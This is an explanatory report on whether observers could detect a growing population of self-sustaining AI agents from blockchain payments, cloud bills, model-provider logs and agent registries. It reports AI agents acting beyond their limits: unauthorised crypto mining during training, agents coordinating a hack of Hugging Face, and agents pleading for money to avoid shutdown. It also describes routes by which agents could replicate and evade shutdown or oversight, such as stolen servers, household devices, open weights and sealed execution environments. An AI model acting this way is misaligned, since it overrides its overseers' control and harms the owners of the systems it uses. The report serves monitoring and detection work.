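# Detecting populations of self-sustaining AI agents from blockchain, cloud and API records

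## What a self-sustaining agent is, and where its activity is recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, sending messages and making payments. Most agents run on an account that a person or a company pays for. A self-sustaining agent pays for its computing and model use from its own income, without anyone else adding money. To keep running, it needs customers to buy what it sells and someone to rent it a machine. Its dealings with them leave records, which engineers call telemetry, on public blockchains, in the billing systems of cloud companies, in the request logs of model providers and on the servers of websites. The question is whether someone reading these records could notice that the number of self-sustaining agents is growing, and how soon.

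### Paying its way, escaping control, copying itself

Definitions of "agent" differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) requires that an agent plan towards goals, handle multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The oversight condition is a poor basis for counting agents because oversight comes in degrees, and the condition covers both an agent whose owner checks on it once a week and one whose owner has forgotten it.

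Whether an agent sustains itself is a sharper matter, because it comes down to arithmetic. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition as a formula. Over some chosen period, an agent funds itself if

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs are inference (running a trained model to produce output), outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, fees on cryptocurrency payments, and waste from failed attempts. Whether revenue covers these costs can depend on the period chosen, since an agent that sells a single large job a month runs at a loss on most days. Qu and colleagues reserve the term "self-sovereign agent" for a stronger kind of system, which also spreads copies of itself across several hosts and revises its own strategies. An agent that only covers its costs is at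 the second of their four levels, and its host can still stop it by switching off the machine, however much money the agent has.

Breaking even is not easy. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, their combined revenue was zero, and they had spent around $2,800 on model use and $360 on other transactions. Three days is a short time to build a business, so the trial is weak evidence about what an agent could earn with more time in a narrow trade. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but revenue alone doesn't show whether it covered its costs. Gifts are hard to classify because they are income of a sort, but they also mean that a person is funding the agent.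 Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) reports on agents that beg strangers for $20 and warn that they will otherwise face shutdown.

An agent can earn money with its owner's full approval, so none of this implies that anything has gone wrong. Qu and colleagues' example of a partly self-sovereign agent that developers built to bring in revenue is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet.

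A rogue agent is one that no person or organisation controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Less serious lapses have already happened. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face over several days. These agents were outside their developers' control for a time, but the developers were still paying for the models. Sourbut (2026) concludes in *Clarifying types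 of rogue AI activity* that agents have broken out of their confines and into other people's systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

Replication means that an agent starts further running copies of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the agent must copy its model weights, code and working environment to other machines without human supervision. The looser definition is better for counting agents, because an agent that calls its model over the internet has no weights to copy and can replicate with just its code and settings. A replicating agent is not necessarily rogue. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats self-copying programs that people launch on purpose as a separate threat from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and neither kind has to earn money.

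The case that most worries safety researchers combines all of these properties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown until a self-sustaining population is running without authorisation. Payment records and server logs have no field for any of these properties, so an observer has to infer them from the data they do contain.

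### Payments on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many computers, which agree on its contents by a fixed procedure and add new transactions in batches called blocks. To use it, a person or program needs a wallet, which consists of an address and the secret key needed to spend from it. The address is a long string of characters that works like an account number. No bank has to open the account, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability of anyone to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification as one of the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies.

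To make a payment, the payer's software writes a short message with the recipient's address, the amount and the fee offered. It uses the secret key to create a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The software sends the signed message to the network, and the computer that assembles the next block includes it and takes the fee. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, stresses that anyone can see pending transactions before they enter a block and that nobody can reverse them once they are final. The finished entry holds the addresses of payer and recipient, the amount, the fee and the signature. It takes its timestamp from the block, usually some seconds after the payer signed.

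An address is a pseudonym that stays the same from one payment to the next, and everything done with it remains readable. If a cryptocurrency exchange that has verified a customer's identity sends money to that customer's address, or the owner posts the address on a web page, anyone who knows of the link can put a name to every payment in the address's history, including those from years earlier. Anonymous payments, such as cash in a shop, can't be linked in this way. Agents are harder to identify because a person and a program can use a key equally well. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) states that "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment".

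Bitcoin and similar currencies fluctuate in value, which makes them inconvenient for paying server bills in dollars. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to hold it at the value of an ordinary currency, typically by keeping reserves and buying tokens back at face value. Agents mostly use USDC, which tracks the US dollar. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) identifies it as the default currency of x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as part of the request. A program on the blockchain keeps the USDC balances and records the payer, recipient and amount of each transfer. It records x402 payments in the same way, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds them indistinguishable on the blockchain from other USDC transfers that use the same authorisation method.

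### Cloud bills, model logs and web logs

A cloud company rents out computers by the hour or the second, and it keeps most of its records to bill customers. It typically collects an email address and a payment method at sign-up, and it records the network address from which the customer logs in. It logs the account and time of each order to start or stop a machine, and measures machine hours, storage and outgoing data. Many companies can also keep flow records, which list the addresses a machine exchanged data with, when, and how many bytes passed, but not the content. The details recorded and how long they are kept vary considerably between companies.

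A model provider sells inference through an API, a channel by which one program requests a service from another. For each call, the provider can log the customer's key, the time, the network address, the model, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by). It may also store the text itself for a while to check for abuse. This text can be unusually informative about an agent because a language model has no memory between calls, so the agent's software commonly resends its instructions, list of tools and recent history at each step. Someone with the stored text of a single call could often reconstruct the previous hour's work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, lists such logs among the most diagnostic traces and among those that outsiders cannot access.

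With an open-weight model there may be no such log, because a person or an agent can download the published parameters and run the model on their own machine, without sending requests to a provider. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state that after release, developers can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to a source. An agent gives up a modest amount of capability by using such a model. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months.

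Using an open-weight model can still leave records. Many customers use these models through a hosting company, which can log calls as any other provider does. The largest ones also need a lot of hardware, as Tse and colleagues note, so an agent that runs one on rented machines avoids a model provider's log but has a larger cloud bill.

A website's server can log the network address of each visitor, the pages it delivers to them, and the time of each delivery. It can also log the name that the visiting software gives for itself, which may be false.

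### One agent's day

Petrel is a hypothetical agent that sells shipping data. It collects arrival times from the websites of port authorities, organizes them in a table and charges freight brokers five cents a query. Its owner set it up in the spring with a wallet and a little money, and it has run on its earnings since.

| Time | Event | Money | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day | Brokers send 400 queries and pay for each one | +$20.00 | 400 USDC transfers on the blockchain; 400 entries in the brokers' own logs |
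| 05:10 | Petrel pays a cloud company for another day of its server | −$3.00 | One USDC transfer; an invoice; machine hours and flow records until the next morning |
| 05:12 | Petrel buys credit from a model provider | −$12.50 | One USDC transfer; a top-up on the provider's books |
| 06:00 | Petrel fetches 2,000 pages from port websites | none | 2,000 lines in the ports' web logs; the same traffic, without content, in the cloud company's flow records |
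| 07:05 | Petrel buys ship positions from a data vendor | −$2.00 | One USDC transfer; the vendor's order record |
| 07:10 to 23:00 | Petrel calls the model 900 times | from credit | 900 entries in the provider's log, with token counts |

Network fees on the three outgoing payments add two cents, bringing Petrel's costs for the day to $17.52. Petrel therefore meets Qu and colleagues' condition with $2.48 to spare. All of the money moved on a public blockchain, so anyone who knew which address was Petrel's, and that a program controlled it, could do the same calculation.

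Even then, the sum could mislead. If the owner sends Petrel $5 after a bad day, the transfer looks much like any other receipt, so an agent that needs a subsidy appears self-sustaining. If the owner loses interest and disappears, nobody controls Petrel any more, but the next day's records look the same. The ledger shows income and costs but gives little sign of whether anyone is responsible for the agent.

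Copies also complicate the count. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which every copy of an agent has its own wallet and another in which all copies share one. If Petrel started nine copies under the first arrangement, they would add nine addresses to the blockchain, and an observer who counts wallets would report a tenfold increase. Under the second, the copies would only add traffic at the existing address, so the observer would report no change.

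Bollinger and colleagues, who looked for agents outside human control whether or not those agents covered their own costs, judged detection from open sources partly feasible. They had no confirmed incident to test their methods on when they published in June 2026, two months before METR's account of the Hugging Face hack. Time matters more for noticing growth than for catching a single agent. Suppose there are ten agents like Petrel today and their number doubles every month. If observers would first notice something at ten thousand agents, the detection lag is about ten months. If they could notice a hundred, it would be a little over three months.

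## What such an agent must pay for, and who could see it

Other people have records of Petrel mostly because it buys things from them. What an agent has to buy depends on where it runs its model, and an agent on stolen machines may buy nothing. Before deciding what to count, an observer needs to know which ways of operating leave records and who holds those records.

### How one agent could become a population

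In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how agents outside anyone's control might multiply, which it called "rogue replication". An agent gets access to a model's weights, makes money, buys computing power, installs copies of itself there, and keeps them running while people try to shut them down. The middle three steps come from METR's earlier paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, and install and improve one's own software on new systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar threat models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies self-replication as part of all of them.

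The 2023 definition deliberately left out escape from a developer, because someone else might leak or steal the weights. Open-weight models require no leak or theft, and every model that completed the copying tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* is publicly available. A download leaves one line in the hosting site's log, among those of everyone else who downloaded the model. An agent running on a closed frontier model would have to steal or recreate the weights and then find far more hardware, and the developer would hold the records of any theft.

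The 2023 paper gives freelance work and cybercrime as examples of how an agent could make money. In both cases, the payer has a record of the payment, and so does the platform or blockchain that carried it. But many honest businesses leave the same kind of record.

Buying computing leaves more detailed records, because the seller has to meter what it sells. It's also a step that models learned early. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers the parts of replication. The AI Security Institute, the British government body behind it, reported that models consistently did well at tasks such as navigating a cloud company's ordering pages. According to Allen and colleagues, models had particular trouble with identity verification. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a business verifies its customers' identities, are therefore an obstacle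 for the agent as well as a source of records.

In 2025, agents were weak at installing copies and keeping them running, but that has changed quickly. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success on one end-to-end test of hacking and copying rose in twelve months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. If the copy runs on a rented machine, the rental company has an order and a customer account, but if the machine is stolen, perhaps only its owner has any evidence. An observer has the most chances to detect an agent while it stays in operation, because a rented machine is billed every month, while a theft of weights happens once.

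### Four ways to live

The table sorts agents by where their computing comes from. An agent can combine several sources, for instance by calling a commercial model while keeping a spare copy on a rented machine.

| Where the computing comes from | Income | Spending | Who holds records | Who sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model API | Sales of a service, often in USDC | Model credit, a small server, data | The model provider (account, token counts, sometimes text); the cloud company; the blockchain | Companies that rent out GPUs, unless they also host the model |
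| Rented GPUs with an open-weight model | The same, but it usually needs more | GPU hours, storage, data | The GPU company (account, machine hours, traffic volumes); the blockchain, if the agent pays that way | The model's developer and every other model provider |
| Stolen servers | None needed | Little or nothing | The servers' owner, and the owner's cloud company or network operator | Model providers; anyone reading payments, unless the agent also trades |
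| Household devices | None needed | Little or nothing | The household's internet provider; sometimes the device's maker | Model providers, cloud companies, anyone reading payments |

No single party appears in the "records" column of all four rows. A model provider with perfect logs could still know nothing about three of them. The blockchain covers at most the first two, and only when the agent uses it, because a cloud account paid for with an ordinary card leaves no public trace.

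Whoever holds a record may also not notice anything in it. A household's internet provider may have traffic volumes for a TV box that connects to strange addresses at night, but it has little reason to look, and the family is unlikely to check. The record holders in the first two rows have more reason to look, because they are businesses that lose money when a customer doesn't pay.

### A monthly budget

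Most large models run on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). An agent that rented one for $2 an hour and kept it on for a 720-hour month would pay $1,440.

The assumed price is realistic for an older card. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives November medians for Nvidia's A100 (released in 2020), its successor the H100, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Advertised prices are higher than what customers pay, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, compared with an advertised median of $3.53.

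| One GPU | Price per hour | 720 hours |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, advertised | $0.48 | $345.60 |
| A100, advertised | $1.94 | $1,396.80 |
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $1,440.00 |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $1,972.80 |
| H100, advertised | $3.92 | $2,822.40 |

An agent that can tolerate interruptions can pay less by renting "spot" capacity, which the seller can take back at short notice. The median spot discount was 46% in the group that includes the A100, so renting an A100 for a month might cost around $750. The largest open-weight models cost more to run because they need several GPUs at once. Eight H100s at the median advertised price would cost $22,579 a month.

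Over 30 days like the one described earlier, Petrel takes in $600. It spends $375 on model credit and $150.60 on its server, data and fees, which leaves $74.40. If it instead ran a model on a GPU at $2 an hour, its costs would rise to $1,590.60 and it would lose almost $1,000. To break even, it would need about 1,060 queries a day instead of 400. With the gaming card, its costs would be $496.20, which would leave $103.80, if a model small enough for that card could do the work.

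So the second way of living favours agents that earn a lot, use a small model, or share a machine with other agents. One GPU can serve several agents in turn, and ten copies of Petrel on a $1,440 machine would pay $144 each. Sharing makes agents harder to count, because the GPU company would have one customer with one steady bill, much like any small firm that runs its own model.

An agent needs customers to cover either budget, and the seven leading models in Bottleneck Labs' trial found none in three days. An agent with free computing doesn't need customers, so experiments on stolen and household machines are relevant here even though they involve no payments.

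### Computing on stolen servers

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm they built at the University of Toronto that uses an open-weight language model to choose its actions on each machine. They released it in a sealed test network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. The model fits on a single GPU. When the worm reached a machine with a GPU, it ran the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to that model.

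The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human involvement after the launch. On average the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share controlled as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

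These numbers overstate how well the worm would do elsewhere. Every machine in the network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran active defence software. The worm also started with access to GPU machines outside the network, which stood in for earlier victims and did its reasoning at first. The researchers acknowledge that the density of weak machines is artificial and that the experiment doesn't test whether the worm could avoid active monitoring. However, they deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect.

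Guan and colleagues call the threat "self-sustaining" because it steals its computing rather than earning money to pay for it. Its costs in Qu and colleagues' formula are therefore nearly zero, and it satisfies their condition without any revenue. It also has no account with a model provider, so there is no key to revoke. The remaining evidence is in the victims' own records, which may show a GPU that is busy when nobody is using it, or machines that suddenly exchange a lot of data. The cloud bill may not help, because a server rented by the hour usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but the bill would rise if the agent ordered new machines on the victim's account.

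### Computing on household devices

In an Anthropic study of the cheapest hardware, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They ran several separate experiments, and readers can easily infer more from the combined results than any one experiment supports.

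One test was whether small models could get a language model working on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. Practice seems to help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the first copies of small models completed the setup 45% of the time, while later copies that could read their predecessors' notes completed it up to 84% of the time.

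Another experiment tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split it across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day if it never stopped. Spread over Petrel's 900 daily calls, that would leave 37 tokens for each answer, fewer than thirty words. An agent this slow could hardly run Petrel's business, although it could perhaps do something that needs only a few decisions a day. For counting agents, the split matters more than the speed, because an observer who counted infected devices would report fifteen agents when the boxes held one working model between them.

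The copying test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such a replicator would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

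Critics objected within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

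The objection that the programs had orders to spread matters if the question is whether an agent would do this unprompted, but a person could give the same orders. The missing login is a more serious objection, and Zhou and Freeman accept it, calling their result an upper bound on real-world success. The objection most damaging to the headline, raised in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), comes from the study itself. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The study therefore showed a large model spreading from outside and a smaller one running slowly on cheap boxes, but not a model that ran on such boxes and spread from them. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged this, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer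 that runs my lights* (2026).

Saxton's experiment, an anecdote from a single evening, gives an idea of what one cheap device can do by itself. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs his lights and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

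### Whether a wallet makes an agent unstoppable

Allen and colleagues at IC3, a cryptocurrency research initiative, use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down. They say someone might deploy an agent intending it to persist, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its confines and replicate. They think even an agent with a harmless task could become dangerous, because it could come to seek more resources and continued operation, which are useful for almost any goal.

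They also argue that no single party has the authority or ability to switch off an agent on decentralised infrastructure. The law also has a gap. American guidance from 2013 places money transmitter duties on businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency, but not on those who merely use it, so regulators mostly encounter crypto users when those users exchange their crypto for ordinary money. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly may never make that exchange. If no human directs its payments, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue.

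The survey also says, based on the 2025 RepliBench results, that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". The 2026 tests show that this is outdated, at least for machines with weak security. The claim may still hold for machines that an agent has to rent from a company that checks identities.

A later chapter of the same survey disputes the popular claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet adds neither, and whoever runs the server can still turn the agent off. The wallet automates payments, letting software pay without asking a person each time, but software can do that through ordinary banks too.

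The two chapters are compatible, because copies on many hosts with different owners are hard to stop whether or not they have money. An agent's money is less secure than "unstoppable" suggests, because Circle and Tether, which issue the largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents use cryptocurrency they have earned to pay for computing and energy on machines outside the large cloud companies. It also proposes running agents inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that hide a program's workings from the rest of the machine. Each machine's owner could still unplug it but could no longer look inside to see what the program was, so an observer could not learn this from the owner.

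### Suspected, probable, confirmed

Public health authorities grade cases of a new disease by the strength of the evidence, so they can start counting before every patient has had a laboratory test. The same method works for self-sustaining agents, because the proof is spread across several companies that rarely share information.

Under a workable definition, an agent is self-sustaining if a language model chooses its actions and, over 30 consecutive days, its own income covers its computing and model use without any person adding money. Thirty days is a convenient period because it is long enough to include a monthly bill and smooth out a few bad days. Everything that spends from one pool of money counts as one agent, and the number of running copies is recorded separately if known.

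| Grade | Evidence needed | Petrel |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One kind of record fits both conditions | Its address takes many small payments at all hours, pays a cloud company and a model provider, and stays in surplus for 30 days |
| Probable | A second, independent record holder ties the same activity to an agent, and no receipt looks like a top-up | The cloud company matches the payments to an account whose server calls a model hundreds of times a day |
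| Confirmed | Someone with direct access verifies that a model makes the decisions, and an investigator traces the income to customers | The model provider's stored text shows the model choosing what to buy, and the brokers confirm that they paid for data |

Agents on stolen or household machines need to be counted separately, because they can meet the second condition without earning anything. A case would be suspected if a machine showed unexplained activity, probable if a second record, such as the network operator's, indicated a running language model, and confirmed if an investigator found the agent running and the owner denied installing it.

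The grade doesn't show whether an agent is rogue. If Petrel's owner has disappeared, Petrel can be confirmed as self-sustaining even though nobody knows who, if anyone, controls it. To call it rogue, an investigator would have to look for the owner and anyone else who holds the keys or the cloud password, and find nobody.

Under this definition, someone who reads only the blockchain can classify an agent only as "suspected". An observer should publish all three counts, because they can change for different reasons. The suspected count might jump tenfold when a new payment service becomes popular with ordinary programmers, while the confirmed count can grow only as fast as investigators can confirm cases.

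## Counting agents in public registries and payment systems

Agents are easiest to count when their owners announce them. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to list an AI agent in a public registry on Ethereum or a compatible blockchain, under the ERC-8004 standard. Payments are also public when made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests and whose designers had AI agents in mind as customers. Both sources give large, fast-growing totals, but most of the registrations are empty or mass-produced, and most of the x402 money has little to do with agents.

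### How to register an agent

ERC-8004 describes three registries, each of which is a contract, a program stored on the blockchain that anyone can call. The identity registry lists agents, and the reputation registry holds ratings of them. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on the main chains in May 2026.

Registering an agent takes one transaction. The owner calls a function of the identity registry and can pass it the address of a file that describes the agent. The registry gives the agent the next free number and creates a token that represents it. It also writes at least two entries on the chain. One records that the token went to the owner, and another lists the agent's number, the address of its file and the owner's address. The owner can sell the token or give it away. The registry also stores an address for payments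 to the agent. This is the owner's address unless the owner proves control of a different one by signing with that address's key.

The registration file gives the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other programs can reach its services, but the contract accepts a registration without a file. *ERC-8004*, the Ethereum standard, acknowledges that the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". Registration does not test whether a program exists, so a person with a wallet and enough money for the network fee can register a nonexistent agent.

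### What stands behind 173,473 registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a blockchain built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
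| Share from batch registrations | 48.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The fourth row comes to about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The paper checks only that the file lists a service, not that anything answers at the address, although its abstract describes these services as "live". A customer could probably reach far fewer agents. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracking site, reports getting answers from 270 of the 2,040 hosts it contacted. One host can serve many agents, so this doesn't convert directly into a share of agents.

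Bulk registration explains many of the empty entries. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 registrations, with up to 182 in a single transaction. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, which were all made within 7.7 hours on launch day and belong to 394 wallets. Only 72 of them had a file that Liu could retrieve and read. Some bulk registration is innocent, because platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address.

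BSC has plenty of valid files, but they are nearly all alike. Two templates account for 85% of the BSC agents that have a usable description. Most agents there advertise trading.

The study also sorts all 173,473 registrations by two scores. One rates the file, with points for a name, a description, a listed service and so on. The other rates upkeep after the initial setup, such as changing the file or replying to a review. Of the registrations, 49.5% are "empty", with a poor file and no upkeep, and 47.0% are "templated-inert", with a good file but no upkeep. Another 2.6% have a poor file but some upkeep. The remaining 0.9%, about 1,600 agents, have a good file and some upkeep, and the researchers call them "genuine".

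That word overstates what the scores show. They measure how carefully an owner maintains a listing, not whether a language model is running. Suppose Petrel's owner had registered it in the spring with a complete file and then lost interest. Petrel would count as templated-inert, along with tens of thousands of copies of a trading template, even while it went on selling data and paying its bills. This report is about agents that can run unattended for months, but the upkeep score counts that lack of attention against them.

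### Why registrations are a poor count

Later totals are much higher. *The Web4 Agent Economy* gives 386,665 registrations on 26 chains on 3 August 2026. ASPERN's tracker showed 1.68 million in the autumn, 12% of them with a readable file. Registrations therefore grew almost tenfold in about half a year, partly because more chains were counted, but this does not show that the number of agents grew as much.

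The August study reports about 10,000 fewer total registrations on Base than the May study, and about 3,000 fewer on Ethereum. The most likely reason is that the May study read the entries directly from the chain, while the August study took its totals from a public interface to the registry. Agents shutting down is unlikely to explain the lower totals, because the standard has no procedure for removing an agent that has stopped running. The total would therefore keep rising even if the number of working agents fell.

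Not all of the registry's better-documented entries are abandoned. The August study sampled wallets linked to agents that advertise tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Of 605 such wallets, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, though a person rather than an agent could have made those transactions.

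The ratings don't help much in finding the working agents. On the three chains in the May study, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback had no proof of payment or link to a task. The study also classes most reviewers as Sybils, fake identities run by a single party, because their first money came from a shared source.

The registry also misses agents because registration is voluntary. Petrel doesn't need to register to sell shipping data to brokers who already know its web address, and a rogue agent would have even less reason to do so. A population of self-sustaining agents could therefore grow without adding entries to the registry.

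### What an x402 payment writes on the chain

An agent can skip the registry, but it can't trade in USDC without leaving some trace of the money. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the payment sequence. If one of Petrel's brokers pays in this way, it runs as follows:

1. The broker's program asks Petrel's server for arrival times.
2. The server replies with the status code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
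3. The program signs an authorisation to move five cents in USDC from the broker's address to Petrel's. The authorisation includes a time limit and a one-off number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
4. The program repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. Petrel's server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it.
6. If it is valid, the server prepares the data, and the facilitator posts the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
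7. Once the blockchain has confirmed the payment, the server delivers the data with a receipt.

A seller can also check and post payments itself, but most use a facilitator because it saves them from dealing with the blockchain.

For each payment, the USDC contract records the usual transfer entry and a second entry with the payer's address and the one-off number. The transaction containing both entries is sent from the facilitator's address. The request, the 402 reply and the description of what the broker bought are not recorded on the chain, though the broker and Petrel may have them in their own logs.

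x402's signing method is older than x402 itself, and shops, trading venues and other businesses also use it. An observer therefore has to decide which of these payments to count as x402. Counting only payments posted by known facilitators misses those posted by unknown ones, while counting every payment with this kind of signature includes many unrelated payments.

Some x402 payments never appear on the chain individually. Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers a service in which buyers deposit money once and then sign payment authorisations. Circle collects these and posts only the net amounts to the chain, covering many payments at a time. If Petrel's brokers switched to this service, their 400 daily transfers would shrink to a few net entries. Public payment counts could then fall even as trade between agents grew.

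### TRM's estimate of the agents' share

The largest totals in the news do not separate agents from other software. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. The article treats all of them as purchases by AI agents. It also reports that around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, and interprets this as developers refilling their agents' budgets. If so, most of these wallets belong to agents funded by their developers, not to self-sustaining ones.

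TRM Labs, another analytics company, tried to work out how much of the money comes from agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) starts with all payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, which total $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions, or about 26 cents each. TRM then removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This leaves $25.62 million, a little under half.

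These screens remove much of the wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves, usually to make a service look busier than it is. The first screen catches the simplest form, where an address pays itself. The other two catch wash trading spread across a handful of addresses, but they also remove honest sellers with few customers. If all of Petrel's 400 daily queries came from eight brokers, TRM would discard all of Petrel's income at this stage.

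TRM then applies two tests to the remaining payers. A payer passes the permissive test, and counts as a possible agent, if a facilitator posted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. Such payers account for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires that the payer kept up this pattern across months and either appears in an ERC-8004 registry or paid more than one seller. Payers that pass it account for 0.6%, or about $154,000 over sixteen months. Hodge puts the agents' recent volume at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is in line with the strict figure.

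The estimated share of agents ranges from 0.6% to 7.5% depending on the choice of test, and these figures are not upper and lower limits on the true share. The tests rely mainly on the assumption that an agent explores different services and so pays different prices, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may have a single purpose and buy from one service, in which case the tests would misclassify them as scripts. An ordinary script could also be counted as an agent, since one that buys from two sellers who charge by the amount of data would pass both tests.

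Petrel fails even the permissive test. It makes the same three payments every day, of $12.50, $3 and $2, which average almost $6. Its brokers' programs fail too, because they pay five cents every time. Neither estimate would include any of the roughly $37.50 that passes through Petrel's address each day, even if all of it went through x402.

The strict test also undercounts a growing population. If the number of agents doubles every month, half of the agents running at any time are less than a month old. A test that requires activity across months leaves out most agents, and the faster the population grows, the larger the share it misses. The registry condition adds little because few payers can meet it. Of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, ASPERN could match only 584 to an agent it could name.

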